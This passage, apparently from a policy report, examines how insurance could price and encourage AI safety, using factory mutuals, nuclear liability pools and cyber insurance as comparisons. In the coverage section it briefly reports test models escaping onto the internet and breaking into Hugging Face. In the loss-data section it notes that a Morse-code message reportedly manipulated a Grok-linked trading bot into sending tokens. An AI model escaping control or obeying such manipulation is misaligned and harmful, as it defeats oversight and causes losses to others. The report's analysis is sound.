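By contrast, when the factory mutuals wrote to mills in 1885 to ask about leaking sprinklers, they could share the answers freely. They sold first-party cover, so mill owners claimed for fire or water damage to their own mills, and nobody was preparing to sue the owners over it.

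Trout thinks disclosure laws are part of the answer and credits them with getting cyber insurers and their customers to focus more on preventing harm. But California's 2002 law also led to the lawsuits that brought in the lawyers. And a company that has to report a breach doesn't necessarily have to explain how it happened, which other companies need to know to learn from it.

### What this suggests for AI

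Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face the same problems, most of them in a worse form. Companies don't have to report most of the harm their AI systems cause. Sometimes nobody will know that AI was involved, for example when a hacker uses a model to write malicious software. Experts don't agree on which safeguards work, so an insurer wouldn't know what to reward. And because most businesses rely on models from a handful of developers, a fault in one model could affect many policyholders at once. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will again set premiums by a company's size and industry, and that AI companies will see little benefit in spending more on safety.

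Schwarcz and Wolff do allow for exceptions, such as self-driving cars. They think insurers may be able to build reliable models of crashes, which are frequent enough to count and hard to hide. AI systems can also fail without an attacker trying to outwit the defences, which should make some failures easier to predict. But the systems change so fast that Schwarcz and Wolff don't expect this to help much outside narrow uses.

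Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require AI companies to test and audit their systems and report the harm they cause. They admit that regulators would also struggle to choose the right safeguards. But a government can make every company report its accidents, while an insurer that demanded the same would risk losing customers. Better records would also help insurers. The two sides largely agree on this, and both welcomed the 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to disclose their safeguards.

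### Did insurers' later demands work?

Trout replies that cyber insurers have learned from their mistakes. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. Some work with cloud companies that already hold much of the information they need. Insurers have also largely agreed to require certain measures, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack).

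These are conditions of cover, like the sprinklers Atkinson told the factory mutuals to require around 1880. A condition's effect, unlike a discount's, doesn't depend on the size of the premium, and the insurer doesn't have to calculate how much each measure is worth. But it must be fairly sure that the measure works, and most of its competitors have to require it too, or customers who dislike the condition will go elsewhere.

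Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably did speed up its adoption, but many companies had other reasons to adopt it, including pressure from software suppliers and their own experience of stolen passwords. Several causes were at work at about the same time, as with Grinnell's sprinkler.

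It is harder to say whether the new conditions reduced claims. Insurers usually report their loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then recovered, but it can recover without customers becoming any safer. Suppose a policy costs $10,000 a year and claims average $3,200 a year, a ratio of 32%. If ransomware doubles the claims, the ratio rises to 64%. If the insurer then doubles the premium, the ratio returns to 32%, even though the customer is as easy to attack as before.

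Trout says premiums have since returned to their earlier levels as well. If companies are paying the old price for the same amount of cover, and the loss ratio is also back to normal, claims must have fallen. The new security measures could be the reason. But if Trout is right that the pandemic caused the surge, claims would have dropped afterwards anyway. Insurers may also be paying less because their policies exclude more.

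To find out, someone would need to compare claims from similar companies with and without each measure. Trout gives no such figures, and the insurers' files may not contain them if their lawyers kept the details out. The factory mutuals' records had many faults, but the mutuals could at least compare 205 fires in buildings with sprinklers to 759 in buildings without them.

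## How did insurers price nuclear plants without a record of accidents?

Cyber insurers started with few records of past attacks, but the insurers that offered to cover American nuclear power plants in 1956 had no accident records, because no American company had yet run a commercial plant. They have sold cover ever since, including after the country's worst nuclear accident.

### Why $60 million was not enough

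In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The next year the government asked a group of insurance executives whether they could insure it. Paulding's *Basic Framework of Nuclear Insurance* (1967) reports that the executives thought they could, but that the industry needed extraordinary amounts of cover.

A car insurer sees thousands of crashes a year and spreads the cost over millions of drivers, but a nuclear insurer would have a few dozen customers and might go decades without a serious accident. A single accident might then cost more than all the premiums the insurer had ever collected.

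Insurers formed a pool, in which each company took a share of the premiums and losses on every policy. The pool offered $60 million of liability cover. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

That still didn't satisfy the electricity companies, which would have owed any damages above $60 million. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy the private cover and promised up to $500 million from the government on top of it. The Act capped total liability for one accident at the sum of the two, $560 million.

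A plant's policy also covers anyone else who helped cause the accident, such as a parts supplier, and all other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. After a severe release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims have to prove that the release harmed them but not that anyone was careless. The insurer therefore has less to gain from hiring lawyers instead of preventing accidents, a practice that was a problem in cyber insurance.

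In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. If an accident costs more than the plant's own cover, the owners of all large reactors now have to contribute. The government's promise shrank as the number of reactors grew, and it ended for large reactors in 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts:

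| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private liability cover | The plant's insurers | $500 million |
| Contributions after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5%, if needed | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full second layer.

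The law requires operators to buy as much private cover as the market offers, so insurers largely decide the size of the first layer. When they raised their limit from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, the NRC changed its rule to match, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023). But the limit has not kept up with inflation. By Arceneaux and colleagues' figures, the original $60 million limit was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, while the actual limit that year was $450 million.

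### How American Nuclear Insurers sets a price

The pool is now called American Nuclear Insurers, and it had 23 member companies in 2019. Arceneaux and colleagues say its underwriters still rely mostly on judgement because there are too few losses to calculate from. The underwriters look at a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment (the structure meant to hold radiation in) and operating history.

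Size and location usually affect the price most. A large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside, however well its owner runs it. Underwriters judge the owner's care by the reactor's operating history, including radiation releases and compliance with regulations. They compare each reactor with the others they insure, then add a charge or give a credit.

Nuclear insurers also have their own engineers, who follow a plant through design, construction and operation. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says they inspect plants to gather information for pricing and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful. According to Trout, their findings feed into an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium.

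The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22% of the $500 million limit. Even if the insurers spent nothing on staff or inspections, a site's premiums would cover one full-limit loss every 455 years.

Nobody can say whether that price is right, so the insurers correct it later. They put about 75% of each premium into a reserve used only for claims, and after ten years they return some of what is left. In 2018 they returned 92% of the reserve from 2008, and they have returned about 62% of all the reserves collected from 1957 to 2008. The factory mutuals similarly returned leftover premiums to mill owners. But the nuclear refunds depend on claims across the whole industry, so a careful operator gets no larger share back than a careless one.

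Insurers reward or punish an individual plant through the surcharge, which is small. If a bad inspection added 20% to the $1.1 million premium, the owner would pay an extra $220,000 a year. Even if the surcharge lasted forever, avoiding it would be worth only $4.4 million today at 5% interest. Owners have much stronger reasons to avoid a serious accident, as the one at Three Mile Island showed in 1979.

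### What changed after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave, the insurers were ready to pay. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use, which some did. The insurers spent about $71 million on the accident, including $29 million on legal and other expenses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

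The owner's losses were much larger than the public's. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* says insurers paid the operator $300 million under its property cover, less than a third of the clean-up cost. The NRC then began to require property cover, now at least $1.06 billion per site, so that owners could afford to clean up after an accident.

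Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that power companies formed after the accident, now sells first-party cover for damage to the plant itself. American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public, and the mutual takes on part of that insurer's risk (27% in 2019). The mutual has its own nuclear engineers, and it can charge each member up to ten times the member's annual premium if losses are bad enough. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries* says it has never done so.

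After the accident, the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice among their operators but doesn't sell insurance. The mutual's members have to join the institute, according to Trout (2024), whose *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes a similar scheme for AI developers. When one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

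### Did the insurers make plants safer?

Some evidence suggests that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. Trout reports that the engineering rating factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the institute. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, also finds that premiums are related to measures of safety.

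The insurers count regulatory performance when they set the premium, so the match with the NRC's reports is partly expected. The match with the institute's index is better evidence, because the institute usually keeps that index private. Neither match shows that an owner made a plant safer to get a lower premium.

American plants have become safer since the 1980s, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by NEI, the industry's trade association. It says the NRC's models show that better performance has cut risk by a factor of three to seven. The insurers, the regulator and the institute were all inspecting plants during this time, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much each contributed. There are also no uninsured plants for comparison, because every operator has to buy cover.

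The timing suggests that the insurers' prices were not the main cause. The pool had insured reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island, and the institute and many stricter rules came afterwards. The mutual probably did more by making its members join the institute than American Nuclear Insurers did with a surcharge. The factory mutuals had similarly made sprinklers a condition of membership.

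### Were the premiums accurate?

Trout's best evidence that the insurers priced the risk well is a 1981 study that worked backwards from their premiums. It found that they were charging as if a reactor would suffer serious core damage about once in 400 years of operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years, using a causal risk model, which works out how accidents could happen instead of counting past ones. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth.

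We can test both numbers against the later record. Since the end of 1982, American reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident. By the formula used for the sprinkler fires, the highest rate that fits this record at 95% confidence is about one in 1,300 reactor-years, so one in 400 is far too high for this period. The insurers may still have been right in 1981. If plants have since become seven times safer, the insurers' estimate would now be one in 2,800, which fits the record. One in 20,000 also fits, and 4,000 reactor-years are too few to show which is closer.

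The insurers may also have been right without knowing the true odds of an accident. Anthony Heyes, an economist writing for the Cato Institute (2002), points out that this kind of calculation assumes someone at the insurance company knows those odds, and he thinks no one does. An insurer that knows little about a risk adds a large margin to the premium, so anyone who works backwards from the premium will mistake some of that margin for expected accidents.

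### The cap as a subsidy

Heyes calls the liability cap a subsidy because operators don't have to insure against the damage above it. He knows of only two formal estimates of the subsidy. The first put it as high as $33 million per reactor per year. The second, which he co-wrote, corrected an error in the first and was about ten times lower. He now trusts neither, because both extrapolate from the insurers' premiums.

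Heyes's own guess of between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour is higher than either estimate. An average American reactor running all year produces about 9 billion kilowatt-hours, so even $33 million comes to less than half a cent per kilowatt-hour.

An accident could do far more damage than the cap covers. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest. Supporters of the Act reply that it guarantees victims a source of money and has cost taxpayers little. No American accident has used up the first layer.

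Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) also objects to the shared second layer, arguing that pooling gives operators no reason to consider the dangers of their own plant or its location. This complaint is largely justified. After a $10 billion accident, the company whose reactor failed would contribute about $100 million to the second layer, the same as the owner of a reactor a thousand miles away. The prospect of losing its plant still gives a company some reason to be careful, but what it would owe the public does not.

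Trout defends a cap on liability by arguing that bankruptcy limits what a company can pay anyway. A high cap with compulsory cover can therefore make more money available than unlimited liability would. The argument is good on compensating victims but weaker on the owner's incentive to take care, because most of the money comes from other companies. Those companies do have a reason to watch one another, which helps explain why they accept inspections by the institute.

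### Terrorism and the pandemic

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear pool raised its limit from $140 million to $160 million and increased its prices only modestly. Insurers reacted very differently to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Before then, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, as Trout describes. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many quickly excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

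The nuclear pool suffered too, losing several members because its policies covered terrorism at nuclear plants. It still covers terrorism, but only because the federal government agreed in 2002 to reinsure such losses, paying part of the insurers' claims. Arceneaux and colleagues say that without this help the pool would probably offer a single limit shared by all plants, as it did before the government stepped in.

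The COVID-19 pandemic also surprised insurers that sold business-interruption cover, which replaces a company's income when it can't operate, usually after something like a fire. They hadn't expected governments to close so many businesses for so long, and they took heavy losses. Life insurers coped fairly well. They had used records of past epidemics to estimate how many extra deaths a pandemic might cause, and regulators had made them hold capital for one.

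Trout concludes that insurers are good at pricing a risk they have identified, such as a nuclear accident, even when they are unsure how likely it is. He says they fail with risks they haven't thought of, such as the 2001 attacks and the effects of lockdowns.

Terrorism doesn't fit the theory well. Trout notes that earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that American insurers hardly reacted. They knew that terrorists attacked buildings, but they didn't expect an attack on that scale. If a loss counts as unforeseen whenever it is much bigger than expected, the theory can never be proved wrong, because we can call any known risk unforeseen after it ruins insurers.

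Business-interruption cover fits even worse. Many insurers believed their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled against them. They must have thought of the risk to try to exclude it, and their mistake was partly in how they worded the contracts.

The nuclear insurers' success is also weaker evidence than it looks. By 2018 they had spent $522 million on claims and expenses, about a fifth of the premiums they had collected. But an insurer that charged far too little for a rare catastrophe would also be profitable until the catastrophe happened. The life insurers are a better example for Trout because they had planned for a pandemic and then had to pay claims from one.

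How much an insurer can lose also matters. Before 2001, insurers often covered terrorism without setting a separate limit or charging for it. Nuclear insurers have never known the odds of a meltdown, but they know that one accident can't cost them more than the plant's policy limit, plus a small sum they might have to advance if other reactor owners failed to pay.

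## What insurance can frontier AI developers buy today?

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, the best-known figure for a frontier AI developer. By comparison, American nuclear insurers offer $500 million of liability cover per plant. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit, five times OpenAI's reported maximum cover.

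The handful of companies that build frontier models supply them to many other businesses, such as banks with chatbots and law firms that draft contracts with AI. Insurers already sell policies to these businesses, and most changes in AI insurance since 2025 concern them. The changes also matter to developers, because a customer that can't insure its use of AI may buy less of it or ask more of its supplier.

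### Cover that nobody priced

Most business policies use wording that predates the spread of generative AI and neither explicitly covers nor excludes it, which insurers call silent cover. Suppose a travel company's chatbot falsely tells customers that a hotel has rats. The company's liability policy covers defamation and doesn't specify who or what must write the statement, so the insurer may have to pay even though it never knew about the chatbot.

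CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that a company's cyber or property policy might also cover income lost when an AI failure stops it from trading. Jones Day is a law firm that advises policyholders, so it has reason to read policies in their favor.

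In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) published a report with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. By the report's estimate, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, is in silent cover. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits if other insurers worry about this exposure. Testudo, a start-up, also benefits. Its chief executive told S&P Global that many insurers don't realise they may have to pay when someone sues over a chatbot's part in a suicide.

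Silent cover does nothing to encourage safety. The travel company gets no discount for testing its chatbot carefully, and because the insurer bears the loss if the chatbot goes wrong, the company has less reason to test it (moral hazard).

Policyholders also cannot rely on silent cover. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media products were addictive. Meta learned what its policies covered only after it had been sued. Coverage for AI agents is similarly uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS describes a review of the incident that recommended that security chiefs check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy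 may not cover what an AI agent does.

### How the exclusions spread

Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to policies that previously didn't mention AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes as the first "absolute" AI exclusion, for several kinds of liability policy. It removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could lose its cover just because someone suing it mentions AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

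What counts as AI can also be unclear. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, raises the question of whether a definition covers chatbots and software that fills in documents, or only systems that learn. A policyholder may not know which of its own programs qualify.

Most American insurers don't write their own wording from scratch. They borrow it from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO made three generative AI exclusions available for general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions of them:

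| ISO form | What it excludes when generative AI causes it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the cover for products and completed work |

An insurer that used CG 40 48 would stop covering the travel company's false story about rats, but it might still have to pay if the chatbot sent a customer down a dangerous mountain path and the customer was injured.

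American insurers usually need approval from state regulators before they use new policy wording. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have applied to use AI exclusions. In April 2026 the news site The Information found that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. In July Verisk confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

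These figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover. The ISO forms are optional, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon. But she told Carrier Management (2026) that customers may resist them when they renew their policies, and that some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium instead.

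CSIS also makes the coverage gap look larger than it is. It reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that shows whether eight kinds of business policy cover each of 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, coverage is available for 13, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk, and nobody expects an employment policy to pay for a data breach. The table does show some real gaps, which are the risks that none of the eight policies covers.

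### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

The $300 million figure for OpenAI comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report, which Reuters summarised in Insurance Journal (2025). People familiar with the policy said $300 million was the upper limit, and another source said the true figure was much lower. They all agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors, 200 times that upper limit.

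A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion plus interest for downloading millions of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). That came to about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) notes that the authors gave up only claims over past conduct involving those works, so they can still sue over what Anthropic's models write.

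Insurance did not pay the whole settlement, according to the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). CSIS writes that the money came from Anthropic's own balance sheet, but the filing does not rule out that insurers paid part of it.

The settlement shows how large a claim against a developer can be, but it has little to do with the dangers that most safety measures address. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon would not have reduced the settlement. An insurer worried about copyright would have checked how the developer obtained the books.

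Anthropic also warns in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves against later claims that they failed to warn investors, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how much cover Anthropic has.

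Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, told the Financial Times that the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for the companies that build models. His main worry is correlated losses, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one developer's mistake. The Geneva Association reached a similar view in 2025. It found that generative AI failed three of nine standard conditions for an insurable risk, partly because the largest possible loss is so big and partly because insurers can't see how their customers use AI.

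### Who pays when a model harms a customer

Developers also limit their losses through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says Anthropic's terms are comparable. A company that spends $200,000 a year on a model and loses $5 million through the model's mistakes could recover at most $200,000.

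Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers from claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights, a promise called an indemnity. If an author sues the same customer for $5 million over something the model wrote, the developer may have to pay all of it. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in its filing, and these are probably of this kind.

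The cap binds only the customer who signed the contract, so a stranger harmed by the model can still sue the developer for the full amount. Because catastrophic accidents would mostly hurt strangers, the contracts protect developers best against the smaller losses that a customer can trace to a model.

### How a captive works

OpenAI has considered covering some of its own losses. Dey (2025) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* that the company discussed setting aside investors' money and creating a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. CSIS says that Anthropic has reportedly explored a captive too, and that Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives since the 2010s for some of their cyber and social media risks.

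In a made-up example, a developer sets up a captive by putting $100 million into a new subsidiary, which obtains an insurance licence. The developer pays the captive a premium of $20 million a year, and the captive promises to pay up to $100 million in claims. In the third year, someone wins $60 million from the developer in court, and the captive pays. The developer's own accounts look steady, but the group is $60 million poorer, just as it would have been without the captive.

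A captive on its own passes no risk to anyone outside the group. CSIS calls it "a balance sheet partition". It can still be useful because it keeps money available for claims and can bring tax advantages. The captive also has to set a premium, so someone in the group must estimate the losses.

A captive can pass on some of its risk by buying reinsurance. For example, it might keep the first $50 million of any claim and pay reinsurers to cover the next $100 million. On a $120 million claim, the captive would pay $50 million and the reinsurers would pay $70 million. The reinsurers therefore have a reason to ask how the developer tests its models, and to charge less if they think the testing is good. If the captive buys no reinsurance, no outside insurer has a financial reason to inspect the developer.

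Unlike a policy from an outside insurer, a captive without reinsurance creates no moral hazard, because the developer still bears its own losses. But it doesn't enable a judgment-proof company to pay for a catastrophe. If the harm comes to $50 billion, the $100 million in the captive would cover only 0.2% of it.

### The specialist insurers

Several companies now sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Most sell to businesses that use AI or build products on someone else's model. CSIS gives these details:

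| Insurer | What it covers | How it examines the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | In at least one case, evaluates the system itself |
| AIUC | AI agents, up to $50 million per customer | Requires a certificate, with outside tests every quarter |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer | No stated safety condition |
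| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI | No stated safety condition |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, as an addition to its cyber policy | Covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

Munich Re has sold its cover, called aiSure, since 2018. If a software company promises that its program will catch 95% of forged documents and it catches only 90%, the policy pays. This avoids much of the difficulty with AI liability, because the customer and the insurer can both measure the loss and don't have to argue about whose fault it was. But a frontier model has no single accuracy rate, and its worst failures would not show up as a drop in accuracy.

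In January 2026, Testudo launched a policy that pays for lawsuits brought during the policy year. The insurer can therefore see each year's claims fairly soon, unlike the asbestos insurers, who were still receiving claims decades later. Armilla arranges policies for two insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, Chaucer and Axis Capital, which bear the losses.

Established insurers are adding AI to their ordinary policies as well. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters won't offer cover until customers have answered questions about how they manage AI. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has tried out policies for companies whose AI-generated content infringes copyright, damages someone's reputation or uses their likeness. In March 2026 the Chinese government told insurers to develop more products for AI, which it treats as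 a priority industry.

None of these products comes with a published discount for a particular safety measure, like the one James North Lane offered for sprinklers in Manchester. AIUC comes closest to the factory mutuals, which made sprinklers a condition of insurance. Its customers must pass an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it developed for the safety and reliability of AI agents. One customer is ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices. AIUC doesn't state a lower price for customers that do far better than the standard requires.

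AIUC also earns money from the policies its certificates make possible, which gives it a reason to pass customers. However, any insurer behind the policies would lose money if AIUC passed careless customers. The outside testers reduce the problem only if they are willing to fail the companies they test.

The coverage limits are very small for a frontier developer. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, so Anthropic took in AIUC's maximum of $50 million about every 13 hours. Large companies often combine policies from several insurers to reach a higher total, and OpenAI may have done so, but matching the copyright settlement would take thirty policies of $50 million each.

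### Do the exclusions slow AI down or make it safer?

CSIS argues that the exclusions mainly hold businesses back, because many can't do what they can't insure. In 2012, for example, nearly all major oil ports required tankers to be insured, so the United States and its allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their insurance. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% saw a need for AI insurance, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it.

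The tanker owners in this example face more pressure to insure than companies that buy AI would, because a port can turn away an uninsured ship, but nobody checks a company's insurance before selling it a chatbot. The pressure would have to come from the company's own customers, who often ask suppliers for proof of insurance, or from managers who don't want to take the risk.

CSIS's report also had a sponsor with an interest in the subject, the nonprofit Fathom, which promotes licensed bodies that would verify AI systems. CSIS recommends that governments license such bodies and, among other measures, proposes a federal backstop for the largest losses.

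Kenneth Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, think worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Cyber insurers began with exclusions too. From 2019, Lloyd's made its members state whether each policy covered cyber losses. Darryl Smith, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, says in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the ISO forms will help insurers define and price AI risk. CSIS agrees that a market will probably form, but notes that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature.

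Exclusions may also make companies more careful. Suppose a company's AI tool has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million lawsuit, an expected loss of $100,000. Testing the tool would cost $30,000 a year and halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $50,000. Under silent cover, the insurer gets all of that benefit, so the company doesn't pay for testing. If the insurer excludes AI, the company gets the benefit and has a reason to test.

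That works for a company that could survive a $10 million loss. A smaller one might stop using the tool, as CSIS fears. If it is judgment-proof, it might instead keep using the tool without testing. The exclusion would then make nobody safer and leave the victim with less money to claim.

An exclusion is also a blunt incentive because it treats careful and careless companies alike. A $50,000 discount for testing would give the same company just as much reason to test, without leaving it uninsured against a $10 million lawsuit.

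*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that uninsured businesses might also push developers towards outside audits, but these businesses have only a few developers to choose from. CSIS reports that even large companies accept contract terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because the alternative is to do without frontier AI.

Exclusions in the developers' own policies would probably have less effect. Even if OpenAI has the full $300 million of cover, it would have to pay four-fifths of a $1.5 billion claim itself, so it already has most of the incentive an exclusion would give it. An insurer could offer it a discount only on the premium for the remaining fifth.

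## What loss data exist for frontier AI, and what could stand in for them?

To price a discount for a safety measure, an underwriter needs to know how many past losses there were, how much they cost, how much activity they came from (the exposure), and which safety measures were in place. The factory mutuals' record for 1877 to 1887 gave the number of fires, the average loss and whether the building had sprinklers, but not the exposure, in this case the number of mills.

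Nobody has a record that good for AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members' opinions on how AI might lead to claims because it had no underwriting or claims data to study.

### What the incident databases count

The best-known public record of harm from AI is the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. By the end of July 2026 its entries ran to number 1618. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 new entries from May, June and July into these groups:

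| Type of incident | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
| Self-driving cars, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
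| Decisions by police, armies and other institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

At least 15 of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there, so he searched the local press for older cases. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. He reports that the database gained only 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, but the later increase may be due to more searching as well as more harm.

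Yearly totals have a similar problem, since counts for the same year can differ. MIT researchers counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). They take their cases from the AI Incident Database and use language models to classify them (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*). Stanford's 2025 AI Index had counted only 233 incidents for 2024. Part of the difference is probably 2024 incidents that the database's editors added later.

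Incidents rose about 2.5-fold in two years, but that figure is of little use to an underwriter without a measure of exposure, such as how much people used AI. If people used AI five times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the rate of incidents per use would have halved. The OECD's much larger collection has about 18,935 incidents and hazards from news reports. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but news coverage is a poor substitute for use.

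*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC's July 2026 report, plots frontier AI incidents against usage in an appendix. That is the right comparison, although the incident count has biases, which the appendix discusses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, who wrote the report, think incidents are becoming more severe because AI agents are gaining abilities faster than they are becoming reliable.

Few AI incidents have a clear dollar loss. In one exception, from May 2026, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok send $200,000 in digital tokens. The harm from a fake video of a politician is much harder to value, and a frontier developer's insurer would probably never have to pay for it.

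### Lawsuits, claims and reports to the state

Lawsuits do have sums of money attached. Hinton reports that artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property suits against AI developers by mid-2026. American investors filed 22 AI-related securities suits in the first eight months of 2026, up from 16 in all of 2025 and seven in 2023. Many of the securities suits are about "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do, so they are little help in judging how safe the AI is.

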